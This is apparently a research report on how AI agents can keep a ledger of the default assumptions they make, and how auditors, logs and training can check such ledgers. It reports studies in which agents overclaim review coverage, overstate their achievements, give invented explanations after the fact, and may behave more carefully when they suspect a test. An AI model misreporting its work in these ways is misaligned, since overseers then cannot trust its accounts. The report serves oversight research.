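The agent should apply the tolerance to the final result, not to the values it used along the way. In Arróyave's work on chromium and nickel, two versions of a model differed in some internal parameters by up to 5.9 times the permitted amount but predicted identical phase diagrams. Someone who uses only the diagrams doesn't need to know which version the software picked.

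### Defaults that matter only in combination

Testing defaults one at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. Suppose the agent assumes an invoice is due at 5 pm New York time on 3 April and pays it at 8 pm Berlin time on 4 March. If only the date is wrong, the payment is three hours early, and if only the time zone is wrong, it is about a month early. But if the supplier meant 5 pm Berlin time on 4 March, the payment is three hours late. The test would have left both defaults out of the ledger because neither changes the outcome alone.

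Averages can also hide a default that matters. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026), a study of how analysts' choices affect their results, describes a toy case with three yes-or-no choices, A, B and C. Switching C always changes a model's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Switching A or B alone always changes it by 5 points, but the direction depends on the other choice. For example, accuracy might be 80% when A and B match and 75% when they don't. Averaged over both values of B, accuracy is then 77.5% for either value of A, so A seems to have no effect. A simple regression therefore gave A and B a score of zero and ranked C as the most important choice.

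Their method avoids this by comparing analyses that are identical except for one choice. It measures the variance of the results within each set, then averages across the sets. Two results 5 points apart each lie 0.025 from their mean, which gives A and B a variance of 0.025² = 0.000625. C gets 0.02² = 0.0004, so the ranking is now correct. Replacing the average with the maximum finds choices that are harmless in most combinations but do serious damage in a few. That version suits an agent that sends payments, because one bad combination can be expensive.

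The number of combinations grows quickly, from 16 for four questions with two possible values each to 16,384 for fourteen. A practical compromise would be to test each change alone and every pair of changes, which takes 105 recalculations for fourteen questions. This would have caught the late payment but could miss a problem that appears only when three changes are made together.

Some defaults can share an entry. When one choice fully determines another, Rewolinski and colleagues merge the two and report a single importance for both. The agent could write "supplier assumed to be German", with American and British as the alternatives, and list the amount, date and time zone that follow from each. The manager probably knows where the supplier is based, so one line would be quicker to check than three. But a German company that writes its invoices in English may use the British number format,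 and then the shared entry would be wrong about the amount.

### Results that cannot be recomputed

An agent can calculate what it would pay under each reading without sending any money. Much other work is harder to repeat. If a user asks for a report on "recent" research and the agent takes that to mean the last two years, it could write a second report covering five. But the wording would differ even between two reports on the same period. The agent would have to compare conclusions instead, and write several reports for each period to see whether the conclusions differ more between periods than within one.

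Arróyave's standard divides work into three kinds of step. A fixed calculation must give an identical result when repeated, and a numerical approximation must agree within a declared tolerance. For a judgment, the record must include the rule behind the decision and the name of the person responsible, because repeating the step may not show whether the decision was right.

A ledger could treat judgments similarly. If an agent chooses a builder for a user who asked for someone "reliable", it can't find out how the other builders would have done. It can still record that it took "reliable" to mean good reviews rather than years in business, name the builder it would otherwise have chosen, and write "effect unknown". If the step can't be undone, an unknown effect is a good reason to keep the entry.

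### Formats people have tried

Thacker (2024), in *assumptions_made*, proposed a field of that name in which a language model lists the key assumptions behind its response. The example is a request to book a table at the restaurant Malone's "next Friday", which leaves open the branch, the time and whether the children are coming. Thacker's list omits the date, which is also ambiguous because some people use "next Friday" for the coming Friday and others for the one after. When one agent works for another, the agent that receives the answer could use the field to correct a wrong assumption or check with the user.

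Thacker suggested telling ChatGPT to end every response with the field, containing "some assumptions," but reported no test of how well this works. The instruction sets no threshold for what to include and doesn't require alternatives. If the agent has already booked the table, the list comes too late to prevent a mistake.

A stricter design requires the agent to write a record before it can act. Coding agents run many of their commands through a tool called a shell, and a developer can make the shell reject any command that lacks a written reason and a label such as "collecting information" or "changing something". Software can then check the label, for example by blocking a command that deletes files if the agent labelled it as collecting information. But a reason for an action needn't mention any defaults. "Paying the supplier by the due date" is a good reason for sending 1,500 euros,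 but it doesn't show that the amount could have been read another way.

Arróyave's decision log comes closer to a ledger because it shows who decided. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the work on the chromium and nickel database, while Arróyave made the decisions that the standard reserves for people. For each of his decisions, the log records a date, a responsible person, a justification and, where one exists, a source. It also includes decisions that the agents made on their own and labels them that way. If an agent starts a new database under the standard, the software pauses at each judgment until a person supplies a name and a reason.

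An agent that received only the record's identifier and some tools rebuilt the database in 2 hours and 38 minutes, for $1.64, and passed all 13 checks. The record was complete enough for someone else to repeat the work. The agent reused the recorded decision wherever the work called for judgment, so the rebuild doesn't show that those decisions were right.

The British government's official guidance on analytical quality, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), recommends a similar record, an assumptions log that describes each assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, who signed it off, when and why. Decisions go in a separate log. An agent's default is usually partly a decision and partly an assumption. For example, reading "1.500" as fifteen hundred is a decision that rests on an assumption about the supplier.

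The draft *Assumptions and decision log guide* adds a range of possible values, links to other assumptions, and ratings for quality, sensitivity and risk. The ratings could help sort the entries in a ledger. The invoice amount would come first, because the evidence for it is weak and a mistake would be expensive.

The accompanying *Example assumptions log* suggests how such ratings can go wrong. Of its eleven assumptions about university data, eight have a high risk rating, which gives a reader little idea where to start. Two of them rest on "team opinion" alone but have a green quality rating, which by the log's definitions requires validated data. The log is only an example, but an agent could just as easily overrate its own guesses. *The AQuA Book* requires the person who formally checks an analysis to be independent of the analyst, and an agent that rates its own entries lacks that check.

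### Action logs and reasoning text

An action log doesn't depend on what the agent notices or chooses to mention, because the agent doesn't write it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that logs also capture the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging.

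A record of tool calls alone doesn't show why the agent made them. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent investigating why users can't connect to a database. The agent makes the same tool calls in two runs, but it checks a component in one run because it is going through the whole system in order, and in the other because the error message pointed to it.

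The reason for a choice may appear in the text the model writes while working through a task. But Vispute and Kadam warn that the model may not state its reason, may invent one afterwards, and will word it differently from run to run. An overseer would also have to search the text for the few choices that matter. Vispute and Kadam propose having the agent fill in fixed fields at each step instead, though they acknowledge that it could invent reasons there too.

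The agent's final report is no substitute for a ledger either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports on their own work mentioned about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report also tended to describe something closer to the plan than what it had done. In the referee analyses, Balaji and colleagues found that 7% to 9% of decisions were in the code but not in the written report. They could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the code from the AI agents' reports alone, and about 53% from the human teams' reports.

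### Asking the agent afterwards

Asking an agent about an odd choice afterwards can't always replace a ledger. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports a case from November 2026 in which an agent filling a grocery cart for Matt Smith, an investor, added four cartons of 18 eggs. Smith checked out, and 72 eggs arrived. When he asked why, the agent replied that it couldn't find "any note explaining why I chose 4" and suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of the shopping list. Smith answered that the list had no line for eggs, and the agent conceded that it had added them without any reason.

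The story rests on one user's screenshot, but the problem is general. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that no later analysis can recover a detail that is missing from every record and has left no trace elsewhere. The agent can still produce an explanation, and an overseer who doesn't remember the shopping list as well as Smith did might believe it.

Long tasks add to the difficulty because when an agent's working text gets too long, the software may replace it with a summary, from which the agent continues. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) studied coding agents after this had happened. In one condition, 31 of 35 agents showed that they knew they were working from a summary or an earlier account. Even so, agents sometimes treated the summary's conclusions as their own findings, and some attributed details to it that it didn't contain.

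An entry written at the time can also be wrong, but the agent writes it while it is still considering the alternatives and before it knows which answer would satisfy a complaint. A ledger is also limited to what the agent notices. Smith hadn't asked for eggs at all, so the list didn't leave the number of cartons open. A ledger would have helped only if the agent had noticed this and written "four cartons of eggs, not on your list" before Smith checked out.

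## How to find missing and false entries

A ledger can mislead because the agent left out a material default or because it wrote an entry that doesn't match what it did. Someone can check a false entry against the payment, but nothing in the ledger shows that an entry is missing.

### Ledger recall and precision

*Ledger recall* is the share of the material defaults an agent used that appear in its ledger. *Ledger precision* is the share of ledger entries that are both true and material.

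In the case of the invoice for "1.500", the agent used three material defaults: the amount, the currency and the date. The hour was also open, but it wasn't material. Suppose the agent writes this ledger:

| Entry | What the agent did | True? | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount read as 1,500 | Scheduled 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| Currency taken as euros | Scheduled euros | Yes | Yes |
| Date read as 4 March | Scheduled 3 April | No | Yes |
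| 5 pm taken as Berlin time | Used Berlin time | Yes | No |

The ledger correctly records two of the three material defaults, so recall is 67%. Two of its four entries are both true and material, so precision is 50%.

If the agent had left out the date, recall would still be 67%, but precision would rise to 67%. A false entry therefore lowers both scores, while a missing entry lowers only recall. Penalizing false entries more seems right, because a manager who reads "4 March" will stop worrying about the early deadline.

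An agent can easily raise either score by lowering the other. Listing only the amount gives 100% precision but 33% recall. Listing every choice it made gives perfect recall, but probably nobody will read the ledger. Both scores also weight all material defaults equally, although a wrong amount would cost the company about 1,500 euros here and a wrong currency about 196.

In real work, precision is easier to measure than recall because an auditor can check the entries one at a time. Measuring recall requires a full list of the material defaults, and if that list already existed, the agent wouldn't need to write one. Auditors can get around this by creating the gaps themselves.

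### Planting gaps

A planted-gap audit works as follows:

1. Start with a task that leaves nothing open and has a known answer, such as an invoice marked "EUR".
2. Remove one fact, and make sure the agent can't find it elsewhere. If the mailbox holds an older invoice in euros from the same supplier, the currency isn't really open.
3. Work out the result under each plausible value, to confirm that the gap passes the materiality test.
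4. Before running the agent, write down what a correct entry would have to contain.
5. Run the agent on both versions of the task. Count how many of the gaps it discloses, and how often it reports a gap in the complete version.

Yadav and colleagues similarly removed the residency from an investor's profile, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to mention the gap in 20 runs. They hadn't asked the model for a ledger, so their result shows only what it reported unprompted.

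Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, offer a good example to follow for the preparation. They planted defects in collections of files and had agents review the files. Before the first run, they recorded each defect and every line an agent would need to read to notice it. They then checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, that it stopped once they removed the defect, and that it needed all the listed files. Similar checks on an invoice would show whether an agent can notice a missing currency, and whether it reports the currency as missing even when the invoice states it.

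An agent that discloses all of 60 planted defaults may still miss some in future. If it misses a share p of such defaults, the chance of seeing no miss in 60 independent trials is (1 − p)^60. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%, which is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials when there are no misses, gives nearly the same answer. A single miss in 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 trials without a miss.

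The trials have to be independent, and 60 runs on the same invoice mostly show how the agent handles that invoice. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes this problem in a test of software that records decisions about agents' actions. The software returned 125,112 decisions without losing a record, so the rule of three would put the loss rate below 0.0024%. But losses were likely only in the few hundred milliseconds around a fault such as a database crash, and Shaw had triggered most kinds of fault just five times. Five independent trials without a failure give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

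Planted gaps test only for the kinds of omission that auditors think of. An auditor who removes currencies, dates and time zones won't learn that the agent also tends to pay from the wrong account. A blank field is also probably easier to notice than a vague one, so an agent could do well on this audit and still mistake a "growth" figure for a net inflow. Auditors could reduce the problem by planting gaps based on mistakes that users have had to correct. Even then, an agent rewarded in training for high audit scores might learn to disclose only the kinds of gap that auditors plant.

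The agent may also recognise that it is in a test and take more care than usual. Smyth and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing neutral prompts, running most models in their makers' agent software and not questioning the agents afterwards, but they still consider test awareness a major threat to safety tests. If agents disclose more when they suspect a test, their miss rate in ordinary work could be well above 5% even if they made 60 disclosures out of 60 in the test.

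### Changing one default and running the task again

An entry is *faithful* if it names the value the agent really used, so that changing that value changes the result. An auditor can test this by experiment:

1. Pick an entry, such as "currency: euros, from the payment form's preset".
2. Make a copy of the environment in which no real money moves, and change only that preset, to dollars.
3. Run the agent several times with each preset, because its choices may vary between runs anyway.
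4. Compare what happens to the payment with what happens to the entry.

| | Entry changes to dollars | Entry still gives euros |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment changes to dollars** | The entry matches what the agent did | The entry gives the wrong currency |
| **Payment stays in euros** | The entry gives the wrong currency | The currency didn't come from the preset, so the entry gives the wrong source |

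Yadav and colleagues' tax experiment suggests how an entry could change while the result stays the same. GPT-4.1 looked up the investor's residency in every run when a checklist required it. It also gave the correct tax rate for investors abroad when the researchers asked for it separately. Yet it reported the payout before tax. If it had kept a ledger, it could have recorded the residency correctly, and that entry would have changed whenever an auditor changed the investor's profile, but the payout figure would have stayed the same.

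The method can also test the reason given in an entry. Swapping two columns cast doubt on Grok 4.7's explanation that the Regular plan was "the standard plan".

If the agent guessed a value, an auditor can add the missing fact to the instruction, such as "amounts are in dollars", because there is no preset to change. The auditor then checks whether the result changes as much as the agent predicted in the entry. This tests the agent's estimate of the effect, but it doesn't prove what the agent had assumed.

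Researchers with access to a model's internals can test the link between its stated assumptions and its behaviour more directly. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models what they assumed about a user, for example that someone who asks "am I in the wrong?" wants reassurance. They then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to its stated assumptions. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how readily the model took the user's side.

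This is evidence that stated assumptions have some connection to behaviour. But one of the nine assumptions had the opposite of the expected effect. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the model more likely to side with the user. A pattern can also influence a model's behaviour in general even if not every statement the model makes about it accurately explains a particular answer. Cheng and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and studied assumptions about what people want, which may work differently from assumptions about dates or currencies.

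An auditor can also look for missing entries by changing something the ledger doesn't mention and rerunning the task. If the result changes and no entry accounts for it, the agent has left out a default. As with planted gaps, the auditor still has to think of what to change, and changing one thing at a time can miss defaults that matter only in combination. Testing three entries with five runs each, plus five runs with nothing changed, takes 20 runs for one invoice, so this audit suits a sample of tasks better than everyday work.

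### Comparing entries with the action log

The action log allows a cheaper check, because the auditor doesn't have to run anything again:

1. For each entry, find the tool call in which the agent used the value, and compare the two.
2. Check the source. If the entry attributes a value to an email, the text of that email should appear in the log before the agent used the value.
3. Work backwards from each action that has consequences. Trace every parameter to the instruction, to the data or to an entry. If a parameter has no source, an entry is probably missing.

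In the example above, this would expose the false date immediately, because the entry gives 4 March and the payment call contains 3 April.

The comparison works only if the log includes everything the agent was given. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions can come from the task, the surrounding software and the model provider, which makes them hard to reconstruct. If the accounting software instructed the agent to use euros and the log omits that instruction, an auditor will think the agent guessed the currency. Kirgis and colleagues consider logs necessary for judging an agent but don't claim that logs are enough.

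People may also search long logs for keywords, which can miss relevant cases. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe looking for agents' refusals to carry out parts of cybersecurity tasks. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few, but when the researchers read the logs, they found clear refusals that used none of these words. Searching for "assume" would presumably miss many defaults in the same way. Dubois and colleagues recommend first reading a sample by hand, including some logs in full, and picking examples of different lengths and outcomes.

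Even a complete log contains only the payment of 1,500, not the other reading of "1.500", which the agent rejected or never considered. It also doesn't show assumptions built into a tool, as with the calculator that treated every investor as an Indian resident. An auditor could match every entry to the log and still not notice that such a default is missing from the ledger.

### Why a simple AI judge is not enough

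Having another AI model read the logs saves time, but the model may accept many claims that a person would reject. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether an agent's log supported the claims in its report, in cases that simple matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 such claims, the model accepted 67% and a person reading the same material accepted 36%. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person rejected. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

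A stronger model with better instructions can catch much more. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of the errors they had found in agents' reports. On 2,356 claims that they had labelled by hand, it found 87% of the false or unsupported ones, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims. When the detector flagged a claim, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the simple prompt. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll" when the list had a "Load more" button, and only the detector caught the error.

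A detector like this could probably help find false entries, which are also claims that someone can check against a log. It is less suited to finding missing entries, because an agent that silently picks a default makes no claim to check.

Yadav and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol as a judge on this problem, giving it 162 answers that models had produced from a single, vaguely named figure. Of these, 96 were wrong. In 44, the model put a false label on the figure, and in 52 it silently chose another valid reading of a vague question. Another 61 were acceptable because the model was right, flagged the problem or asked about it. The other five fell into neither group.

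| What the judge received with each answer | False labels it named (of 44) | Wrong answers it passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers it rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and intended meaning | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| The same, plus the data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| The same, plus the data and field definitions | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| Question and data only | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| Question, data and field definitions | 40 | 42 | 17 |

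Giving the judge only the data made it more lenient, presumably because the figure in the answer matched the figure in the data. Adding field definitions solved most of the labelling problem. But the judge still passed 42 of the 52 silent readings unless it was also told what the user had meant. This was correct under its instructions, since a silent reading does answer a vague question as worded.

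In ordinary use, nobody can tell the judge what the user meant. Yadav and colleagues suggest instructing it to fail any answer that doesn't state its interpretation, which is close to requiring a ledger entry, but they didn't test this. The judge with definitions also rejected 17 of the 61 acceptable answers, so an office that relied on it would delay a lot of acceptable work.

### What agents leave out of their own accounts

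Nobody in these studies asked agents for a ledger, but agents' reports on their own work give some idea of what to expect. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* analysed 5,115 coding sessions and found that an agent's final report referred to 9.4% of its actions on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

Most of this omission is harmless. If an agent opens an invoice twice or lists the files in a folder, the payment doesn't change, and the details are in the action log. But with a material default, a different value would have changed the payment, and the log contains only the value the agent picked. The 9.4% therefore doesn't measure ledger recall, because an agent could mention three of its 59 actions and still disclose every default that matters.

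Smyth and colleagues studied omissions that do matter. They asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, and to report how they had chosen what to read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread, even though each collection was small enough for the model to process at once. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. In about half of all the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in a further quarter it didn't mention the gap.

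Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone needed to look further.

The instruction covered every file, so leaving one unread isn't a default. But an agent that skips a file and reports no problems is in effect assuming that the file has none, and most agents didn't disclose that they had skipped files even when the prompt asked about the scope of the review. The rates may be higher than in everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

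Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%) from ordinary coding sessions. They also analysed 339 faulty claims from cases where an agent backed down after a user challenged it. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. In others, it had attached real evidence to the wrong thing. One agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the old version.

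A ledger entry could be wrong in the same way. An agent might write "currency confirmed from an earlier invoice" when the earlier invoice came from a different supplier. The log would show that the agent had opened an invoice, so an auditor would have to read the invoice to find the mistake.

Yang and colleagues drew their reports from the same public collection of coding sessions as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. Neither shows how agents report on payments or office work.

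### Records that software enforces

Audits find problems after the fact or in a sample of tasks. Software can also check each action before it happens.

She and colleagues do this with *provenance analysis*, which traces each part of an action to its source. Their system checks whether the tool suits the step the agent is working on, and whether each parameter that should come from the context does. It then asks a model which actions the context would support, without revealing the agent's proposed action, so that the model doesn't simply justify it. If the context supports more than one action, the system blocks the agent.

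For the invoice, "1500" should pass the parameter check because the agent can derive it from "1.500". The last check should stop the payment because "1.500" could equally mean 1.5. She et al. block such actions, but a ledger system could instead require an entry for each alternative that hasn't been ruled out.

Across eleven models, the provenance system let through fewer faulty runs than a plain AI judge. On 148 runs in which an agent had acted wrongly, mostly on incomplete instructions, the judge let through 44.3% and the provenance system 2.1%. On 62 faulty runs from a set of office tasks, the judge let through 32.4% and the provenance system 18.7%. The provenance system also interrupted fewer of the runs in which agents had done their office tasks correctly (13.0%, compared with 31.2% for the judge). On 34 runs that people had assessed as sound, it interrupted slightly more than the judge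 (14.5% compared with 10.9%), but the sample is too small to show whether that difference is real.

Each case cost about 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the judge, and took 2.9 seconds with one fast commercial model. The system skips actions that only look things up, so it would examine a payment but not an answer about a fund's returns. It also relies on the agent's own plan, so a wrong action can look well supported if the agent misunderstood the task from the start.

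*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a record detailed enough for someone to derive the decision again from it alone. The record includes the goal, the version of each rule that applied, the options considered and the reasons for rejecting them. In a test on existing sets of rules, all six of Chernov's audit questions could be answered from these records, but only two could be answered from an ordinary log of approvals and refusals.

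This works because fixed rules choose among listed options. No such rule settles whether "1.500" means fifteen hundred or one and a half, and if the agent never considers the second reading, the record won't include it. Chernov didn't measure how well the system comes up with options, or how quickly it makes decisions under load.

Before each tool call, the agent's software requests permission from Shaw's software, which checks its rules and saves its decision to a database before replying. If it can't save the record, it returns an error. Under the strict setting, the action then doesn't run. By default, the action runs anyway, and the agent's software notes that it ran without a decision.

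Shaw sent 155,946 requests while crashing, freezing or slowing parts of the system, and every decision the software returned was on record. In a comparison test, Shaw let the database confirm records before they were on disk. Crashes then erased the records of seven decisions over five runs, and the system's check for tampering still passed each time because only the newest records were missing.

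Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the load was low. On a laptop, the system handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, so an office with forty invoices a week would hardly notice the extra time. A record shows that the system made a decision, but not that the action was completed. In 287 cases, the system recorded a decision but the software that requested it never got a reply.

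A saved record proves that an entry exists, but the entry may be false and others may be missing. For example, a payment tool could require a currency entry before it runs, and the agent could write "euros, as stated on the invoice" when the invoice states no currency. The tool would then send the payment, even if the ledger had no entry for the date.

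## Prompting and training agents to record their defaults

Audits and enforced records deal with a ledger the agent has already written. Developers can also try to get a better ledger from the start by asking for one in the prompt or building required fields into the agent's tools. They can train the model too, either on examples of good ledgers or by rewarding it for writing them.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains agents to disclose their assumptions. Researchers have tested prompts and required fields fairly directly, but the evidence on training comes from related problems, such as training a model to report that it broke an instruction.

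### Asking in the prompt

The closest test of a prompted ledger is *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026), which collected 180 short coding tasks with incomplete instructions and had models list the assumptions in the finished code. In the main example, the user requests a login system without specifying how to store passwords. The code uses MD5, an old method that passes functional tests but is no longer secure.

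In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, simply asking the model to list its defaults scored only 0.41 on F1, which combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1. A two-step prompt scored 0.59. The model first had to find every decision in the code that the instructions didn't require and name a realistic alternative to each, before filling in a form.

The best open-weight setup across all 180 tasks pooled the lists of two models. It scored 0.82 when an entry only had to be about the right kind of decision, such as how to handle errors, but 0.66 when it had to identify the actual decision. The lower figure is more relevant to an overseer, who needs to know which choice to check. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists, and developers checked only those for 30 tasks, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. All the models are now old.

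Other researchers have prompted models to ask about gaps instead of listing them. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous factual questions and simulated a user with fixed preferences. If the model assumed something wrong, the simulated user corrected it. If it asked about something the user had no preference on, the user told it to use its best judgment.

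| Instruction to the model | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Average length in turns | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.90 | 63.5% |
| Ask if something is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.20 | 59.8% |
| Longer guidance, based on past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.10 | 64.7% |

The simple instruction prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversation. Much of the extra length came from the model repeating questions that it had already asked or the user had already answered. To write the longer guidance, Dutta and colleagues had an AI tool look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations. The longer guidance avoided most of the repetition but prevented far fewer wrong assumptions than the simple instruction did.

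Yadav and colleagues got a similar result with a small open-weight model. They prompted it to state what the question was about and what each data field measured before it answered. On the vaguely named figures, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53. But the model asked the user a question in 33 cases, up from 1, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to 0. Even when the data had clear labels, it asked in 21 of 53 cases. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful.

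Telling an agent to "list all your assumptions" would probably have the same weakness. The agent would list more of the defaults that matter, but also many that don't.

### Requiring a field

A developer can go further and require the agent to supply a fact before continuing. Yadav and colleagues compared this with just mentioning the fact. Their agent had to calculate either the payout or the tax when an investor sold a fund, and each calculation depended on one fact in the investor's records. The payout depended on whether the investor lived in India, and the tax depended on an earlier gain that year, which had used up part of a tax exemption.

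With no prompting about the fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked it up in 2 of 10 runs. When the researchers mentioned the fact in a tool's description, the model looked it up in 1 of 10, though ten runs are too few to rule out that a mention helps somewhat. When they demanded the fact through a required tool argument or a one-line checklist, the model looked it up in 10 of 10 runs and answered correctly every time. When they named the lookup tools after the facts they returned, without demanding the fact, the model found it in 9 of 10 runs and answered correctly in 8.

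The demand had to name the right fact. When the researchers demanded unrelated facts, the model opened the profile but got the overseas investor's payout right in at most 1 of 5 runs. So the developer has to know in advance which facts matter.

Filling in a field also doesn't ensure that the agent uses its content. With the tool that treated every investor as a resident, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's status in 15 of 15 runs but repeated the tool's figure in 14. Given a checklist, GPT-4.1 looked up the decisive fact in 10 of 10 runs but was right in none.

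A ledger entry could be correct but useless, since an agent might write "currency: dollars" and then send euros. One solution is to have the payment tool read the currency directly from the entry, so that the payment has to match it. Yadav and colleagues propose a similar design for tax, in which the investor's facts are required inputs taken from the records and a program calculates the tax under the current rule. They tested parts of this design but not the whole.

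A required field can lead to a false entry, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded "resident" for the investor whose residency was missing. A better form would accept "unknown", so the agent wouldn't have to choose a residency status, though it could still write "resident".

Newer agents may not need a demand to find an available fact. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered correctly in every run, with or without one. For such agents, a required field may be more useful for recording what they couldn't find, but this experiment didn't test that.

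### Training on examples

In supervised training, a developer shows the model many examples of the output it should produce. For a ledger, each example would contain an incomplete instruction, the agent's work and a good list of defaults.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used this method to teach a small model to ask questions about incomplete bug reports. They trained it on 3,000 examples and passed the answers it received to a separate coding agent. The agent fixed 24.2% of the bugs, compared with 22.4% without any questions. The trained model often asked for details that were already in the report, and it relied on questions that would suit almost any bug.

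Another problem is that an entry's truth depends on what the particular agent did. An agent that copies "currency taken as euros" from an example but pays in dollars writes a false entry. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) make the same point about explanations in general. Nobody can prepare one set of correct explanations for every model, because models make decisions for different reasons.

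They also found that a model can learn to recognise an influence on its answer without learning to disclose it. They trained two small models to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. Both models got much better at this, but when asked to explain an answer, they often responded generically and left out the word. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the training covered only the yes-or-no question. The result suggests that the examples for a ledger should be complete entries, not just labels such as "something is missing".

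### Building tasks with a known gap

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This avoids the problem of copied entries because the scorer can compare each ledger with what the agent did in that attempt.

Developers can also train agents on the planted gaps that auditors use. Suppose a developer removes the currency from an invoice for 1,500 euros and lists the correct payment for each plausible reading, such as euros or dollars, on an answer sheet that the agent can't see. The agent receives the invoice, writes its ledger and schedules the payment in a copy of the accounting system where no money moves.

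The answer sheet lets a program check the payment and the ledger separately. If the agent schedules a payment of 1,500 dollars, that payment is valid under one reading, and a true ledger must contain an entry for dollars. An entry for euros would be false, even though euros are also a valid reading.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce such tasks in bulk. A language model marks the facts in a complete task and estimates how much each one matters and how easily an agent could guess it. It then deletes a fact or replaces it with something vague. Vague wording can be harder for agents than deletion, because an agent that reads a phrase such as "the file" may confidently assume it knows which file the user means.

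The researchers then ran agents on each incomplete task to see what the missing fact changed. From 13 office tasks, they made 233 incomplete versions:

| What happened without the fact | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| The agents always failed | 146 |
| The outcome varied between runs | 54 |
| The agents reliably worked out the fact | 15 |
| The removal had created a different, valid task | 18 |

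The last group is unsuitable for training. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", nothing is missing, and an agent that lists everyone has done what the user asked. But the 15 versions in which agents worked out the fact could be useful, because the agent should learn not to record facts it can work out in its ledger. Complete tasks would serve the same purpose.

As in an audit, the developer must check that the removed fact doesn't still appear elsewhere. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared complete and incomplete versions of each task to see what information remained in the tools' names, descriptions, returned data and error messages.

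Huang and colleagues also show that scoring task completion alone isn't enough. When they left out restrictions or made them unclear, such as limits on which data the agent could open, the task completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that complied with the restrictions fell by 73 points. Agents had no way to know about a restriction that was missing altogether, but under separate scoring they could still earn full marks for their ledgers.

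### A reward with four terms

The following reward is an illustration, and nobody has tested it:

R = 3T + D − 2M − 0.5V

T is 1 if the payment is correct under one of the valid readings, and 0 otherwise. D is the number of material defaults the agent disclosed correctly, M is the number it missed, and V is the number of trivial or false entries. A false entry also leaves the real default undisclosed, so it counts under both M and V and is penalized more than leaving the entry out.

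In the earlier example of the invoice for "1.500", the amount, the currency and the date were material defaults, and the hour was trivial. Suppose the agent schedules 1,500 euros for 3 April and writes one of three ledgers:

| Ledger | T | D | M | V | Ledger score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The amount only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |
| The amount, currency and date | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
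| The same three and ten trivial entries | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 1 |

The payment is the same in all three cases, so only the ledger changes the reward. The complete, short ledger wins easily.

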